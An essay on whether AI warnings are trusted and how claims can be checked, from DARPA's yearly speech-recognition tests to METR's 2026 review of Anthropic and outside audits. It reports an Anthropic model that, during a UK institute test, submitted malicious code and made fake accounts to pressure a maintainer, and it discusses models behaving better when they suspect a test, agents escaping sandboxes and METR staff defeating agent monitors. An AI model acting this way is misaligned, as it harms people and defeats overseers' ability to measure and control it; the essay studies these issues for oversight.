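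These studies transfer poorly to AI. A person in Alabama has seen tornadoes, receives several warnings a year and can easily take shelter in a minute. Nobody has seen a machine escape human control and cause a catastrophe, and most useful precautions would require governments or companies to act. JungKyu Rhys Lim told Nautilus that people's response to tornado warnings may be a poor guide to how they would respond to an unprecedented dam breach. In Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, the siren for an upstream dam went off by mistake eight times in four years. The first time, cars jammed the roads out of town. During later false alarms, the mayor would drive to the evacuation site and find nobody else there. But after Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, some residents said they would be better prepared next time, though others said they would never trust the agency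 again.

AI's history also contains few false alarms in this sense. Dostert, Rosenblatt and Roberts promised useful machines and did not warn of any danger. The alarm over cybernation comes closer, and it faded while unemployment was falling. A resident of Carnation was discounting a siren that had itself given false alarms, but someone who rejects Hinton's warning because of Simon's chess forecast is discounting it because a different person was too optimistic.

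### The disappointment of 2025

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which Altman compared to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Many users thought it only a modest improvement. That December an article reposted by Low (2025) announced "a much-needed hype correction" and said it was now obvious that large language models were not the way to artificial general intelligence. The article still called AI "really good" and mainly criticized the claims people had made for language models.

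White House officials drew a broader conclusion from the release. Days later, Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong, because the leading models were performing at similar levels and none was pulling ahead by improving itself. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent general intelligence had been harmful and was now effectively disproved. Some safety advocates worried about raising a false alarm, since anyone who had named 2027 would look foolish if the year passed uneventfully. In November, Kokotajlo gave a date of around 2030, with a great deal of uncertainty.

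One disappointing release was weak evidence against the fastest forecasts. To use invented numbers again, suppose an official had put the chance of very rapid progress at 20 per cent, and thought a release as disappointing as GPT-5 was half as likely if progress was rapid as if it was slow. The official should then have lowered the estimate to 11 per cent. Krishnan spoke as if the chance were close to zero.

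The next year's results counted against the people who had declared the matter settled. In July 2025 the best AI score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI. The major proofs of that autumn followed. Sacks's observation about competition has held up better, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all still have models near the front. The gains of 2026 show that capability can rise sharply within about a year of a disappointment, so one poor release is a bad reason to stop preparing, even though the gains do not establish that a catastrophe is coming.

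### Public opinion in 2026

Polls find a great deal of public concern about AI, which suggests that the field's old failures have not made the public dismiss warnings. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. Our World in Data reports that 73 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll that September were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one.

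These answers do not measure how much people believe AI researchers. Someone may fear AI because of films, a lost job or dislike of the companies that sell it. People can also tell a pollster they are "somewhat concerned" without giving anything up, whereas a voter who supported a halt to AI development might have to give up useful products. Most respondents have probably never heard of the Georgetown translation demonstration or the autonomous land vehicle, so they could not hold either against AI researchers.

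Specialists and officials are more likely to know the history. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter that cites Haigh's columns, asks whether professional opinion can still dampen exaggerated claims when social media reward them. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress in 2024 that people in policy discussions often treated general intelligence as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy", while scientists and engineers at AI companies pursued it as a serious goal.

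## Who can check the claims: from speech-recognition tests to outside evaluators

Officials who suspect a marketing ploy would have less to argue about if outsiders could check what AI companies say. DARPA and its speech researchers built such a check in the 1980s, after a dispute over tests had helped end the 1971–1976 speech-understanding programme. Outside evaluators are now attempting something similar, but the companies they examine decide whether to give them access.

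### Yearly tests for speech recognition

AI's goals are easy to state in everyday words, such as a machine that thinks or learns, and the National Research Council points out that this makes progress hard to measure. Turning such a goal into a number takes deliberate effort, and nobody had made that effort in 1971. A proper review came only after DARPA had stopped paying. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research persuaded Robert Kahn to fund a study, with visits to every site, to record what had worked and what had failed.

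When DARPA returned to speech recognition research in 1984, it agreed on the tests with its researchers beforehand. It then worked with the National Bureau of Standards, a government measurement laboratory that later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to hold yearly evaluations on specially designed tasks and recordings.

In a test of this type, each laboratory develops its system on shared recordings, then runs it on new ones and hands in the transcripts. The referee compares the transcripts with what the speakers said and counts the words that are wrong, missing or added. The word error rate is that total divided by the number of words spoken. If the speakers said 10,000 words and a system got 600 wrong, missed 250 and added 150, its error rate would be 10 per cent. Because every laboratory is tested on the same new recordings, none can prepare rules for particular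 sentences, as Paul Garvin had done for the Georgetown translation demonstration.

In the example of two laboratories competing for money, inflated promises benefited a laboratory when the funder was unlikely to check them before the next round. A yearly test makes an early check almost certain. A laboratory that promised a 5 per cent error rate and scored 10 would have to explain the difference to a sponsor who could see its rivals' scores. Nobody seems to have compared speech researchers' promises before and after the tests began, so the tests' effect on overpromising is an inference. DARPA's continued support for speech research is weak evidence of such an effect, since the agency might have continued it simply because the systems were improving.

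AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI took part without DARPA contracts, so the scores evidently mattered to people outside the program. Some researchers praised the tests for helping buyers as well as scientists. The council reports that every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques, which soon reached commercial products.

The council adds that this may have narrowed the range of methods people tried. A new method that needs five years to overtake the old one will look worse in four yearly tests. Critics saw the evaluations as a symptom of DARPA's retreat from basic research. The history of speech recognition gives them some support, because the statistical method James and Janet Baker developed at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s was unfashionable there. A later account described their system as having no grammar and no rules, "nothing but numbers".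 It soon outperformed its competitors, so a yearly contest might have won it supporters sooner, but might equally have discouraged the Bakers in their first year.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks of its own technology. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has reviewed several of them. On 5 November 2026, METR published a more ambitious study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change came from using AI to do AI research.

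The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A passage from the report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), shows that they could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. No outsider had comparable access to DARPA's forecasts in 1983.

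METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figures behind that conclusion are close to the company's own earlier figures, but both sets are uncertain.

| What the figure describes | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement of the rate of improvement, compared with the earlier rate | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 |
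| Growth in Anthropic's index of benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | None given | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same comparison with every developer's models included | 1.4 | None given |
| Anthropic's public statement in August on how much AI speeds up its research | Less than 2 | None given |
| METR's calculation from an indicator in the private version of that statement | 1.97 | None given |

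METR suggested two reasons why including other developers lowers the estimate. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR also warned that progress might be slower on messy tasks, which a computer cannot grade.

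Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that it had accepted redactions and to say whether they mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

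Anthropic's reason is plausible, and also convenient for a company with competitors. Redaction on this scale was not inevitable. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and said that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions. But that study was about misbehaving agents, and a rival could learn more from figures on how fast a company's research is progressing.

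### A risk report that said too little

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up the company's research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version METR read in private was less definite. Its central estimate was just under twofold, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

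The public wording may still have been literally true. Anthropic was describing how much AI speeds up its research, whereas METR's headline figure covers acceleration from every cause. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, AI alone speeds up research by a factor of about 1.8. The public version left out the company's uncertainty, in particular its admission that the true figure might be higher.

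This is the reverse of overpromising, because Anthropic told the public less than its private evidence supported. Its safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which may have given it a motive to prefer a low figure. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and might have wanted investors to hear how quickly it was advancing. Neither motive is documented, and the authors may simply have been cautious about an uncertain number.

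METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger study, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Five days later, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that, as she read them, the report and the policy suggested the company had already crossed the threshold.

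METR had already criticized the company's reasoning in its review of the February 2026 report. METR (2026) said the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions. METR also said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it. METR examined this possibility in the autumn.

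Historians could compare DARPA's private doubts about Strategic Computing with its public claims only years after Congress had approved the money, but METR compared a private estimate with the public one within three months. METR could do this because Anthropic allowed it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with revealing alarming facts that no law forced it to disclose. It also says Congress should see the unredacted study and supports a proposal to subpoena the company.

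### Evaluators who need an invitation

In the speech evaluations, the funder wanted the tests, so a contractor that refused to take part would have risked its funding. METR's position is weaker because the organisation it examines controls the evidence and can stop providing it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a good deal of money. It acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies. Unlike a government bank examiner, METR needs the permission of the companies it evaluates to stay. Gyges also suspects that part of METR's funding comes indirectly from investors in Anthropic, but concedes that the most important link is unproven.

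Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly contradicted the company giving it access. The November reports are good evidence that METR can criticise its host, but they don't show what it might have softened or left unasked. Donors have also given it some protection. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If Anthropic shut it out, METR could still pay its staff, but it could not repeat the study. Other companies might also hesitate to admit an evaluator that had embarrassed its previous host. The need for access can therefore influence an evaluator, just as the need for a grant can influence a researcher.

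Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the equity condition more easily than the condition of operational independence. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices and kept the authority to require redactions.

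Access is also of limited use without an agreed test. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before there is anything definite to audit. Companies rarely state their safety claims in a standard form that somebody could prove false, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. A model may score well on a published safety benchmark only because its training taught it to do well on that benchmark.

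Some parts of the work are closer to the speech tests, because a company can repair a weakness that one tester finds and another tester can then try again. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to watch its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI.

### Audits by agreement and by law

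Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, but in September 2026 it had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The first auditors may therefore start work before they know what standard to apply, whereas the speech researchers and DARPA settled their criteria before scoring any systems.

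According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an Illinois law of July 2026 is the first state law to require large developers of advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. A company cannot avoid a required audit by withdrawing an invitation, but it could still look for an agreeable auditor if it is free to choose and pay its own. This is a familiar weakness of financial auditing.

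Anthropic's statement about its threshold appeared in a securities filing, where false claims carry a legal penalty. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or a misleading omission. DARPA's promises to Congress carried no comparable risk. However, shareholders usually sue after losing money, so companies have a strong reason to list every danger they can think of. A warning in such a filing is therefore weak evidence that the company is worried, and an admission that it has crossed a particular threshold is more informative. The law protects only investors, though a serious accident could harm many other people.

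The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, sometimes before their release, is closer to the old Bureau of Standards. In July 2026, during one of its tests, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published an investigation of the incident in October, even though it had itself run the test with internet access switched on. As a public body, it does not need AI companies' money, but it still relies on them for access to unreleased models.

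### The government as gatekeeper and customer

AI companies, in turn, need governments to let them sell their products. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in the legal publication Lawfare describes both cases and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. The administration says its arrangement for examining models before release is voluntary, and the executive order that set it up disclaims any licensing requirement.

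In these cases a government clearly changed what companies did, but it is harder to say whether it also changed what they said. A firm whose best models have been taken off the market has good reason to avoid offending the officials responsible, so it could say less about risk, or less about how capable its models are. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether officials applied a sensible test, because in early November the administration was refusing to release information about how it examines models, according to The Information.

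Military customers create a different problem, because secrecy can prevent a supplier from checking its own assurances. During the war with Iran in 2026, American forces chose targets with the help of Maven, a Palantir system that reportedly ran Claude. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. Press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Amodei was giving a general assurance about a use of his product that he could not inspect, though nothing in this suggests that a contract changed what Anthropic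 said about safety.

### Scoring a danger that has not happened

Companies and evaluators could copy several features of the speech tests. They could agree in advance what a test will measure and which result would count as failure. A referee with no product to sell could keep the test material secret until the test begins and give every company the same tasks. This would work for questions such as how often an agent breaks out of a restricted computer, or how often a monitor detects the breakout.

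Sharing results would be harder than it was in speech recognition, where DARPA was happy for every laboratory to copy the best recogniser. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to stop other developers from learning from it, and people who want AI development to slow down might agree with that decision. A referee could see the evidence in confidence, but the public would have to trust the referee.

Some AI models can also suspect that they are being tested, a problem speech researchers never faced because a recogniser processes a test recording exactly as it would any other. In December 2026 the UK institute reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate its safety.

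The largest difference is in how much evidence a year provides. A speech test with 10,000 words gives a system 10,000 chances to make a mistake. If the errors are independent and the measured rate is 10 per cent, the true rate is probably between 9.4 and 10.6 per cent. A year without an AI catastrophe is a single observation. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, ten years without one would still be 90 per cent likely, compared with 99 per cent if the chance were 0.1 per cent, so a decade without a catastrophe would hardly help anyone tell the two risks apart. It would take about 300 years without one to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk was below 1 per cent, even if the technology did not change.

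Evaluators therefore have to measure smaller failures and reason from them to larger ones, and no test can confirm the last step of that reasoning before a catastrophe happens. They can at least set the smaller measures in advance. Anthropic had done this with its early-warning threshold, but METR still thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold months before it said so. DARPA and its contractors had a similar dispute in 1976 over whether HARPY had met its target, even though they had a finished machine to test.
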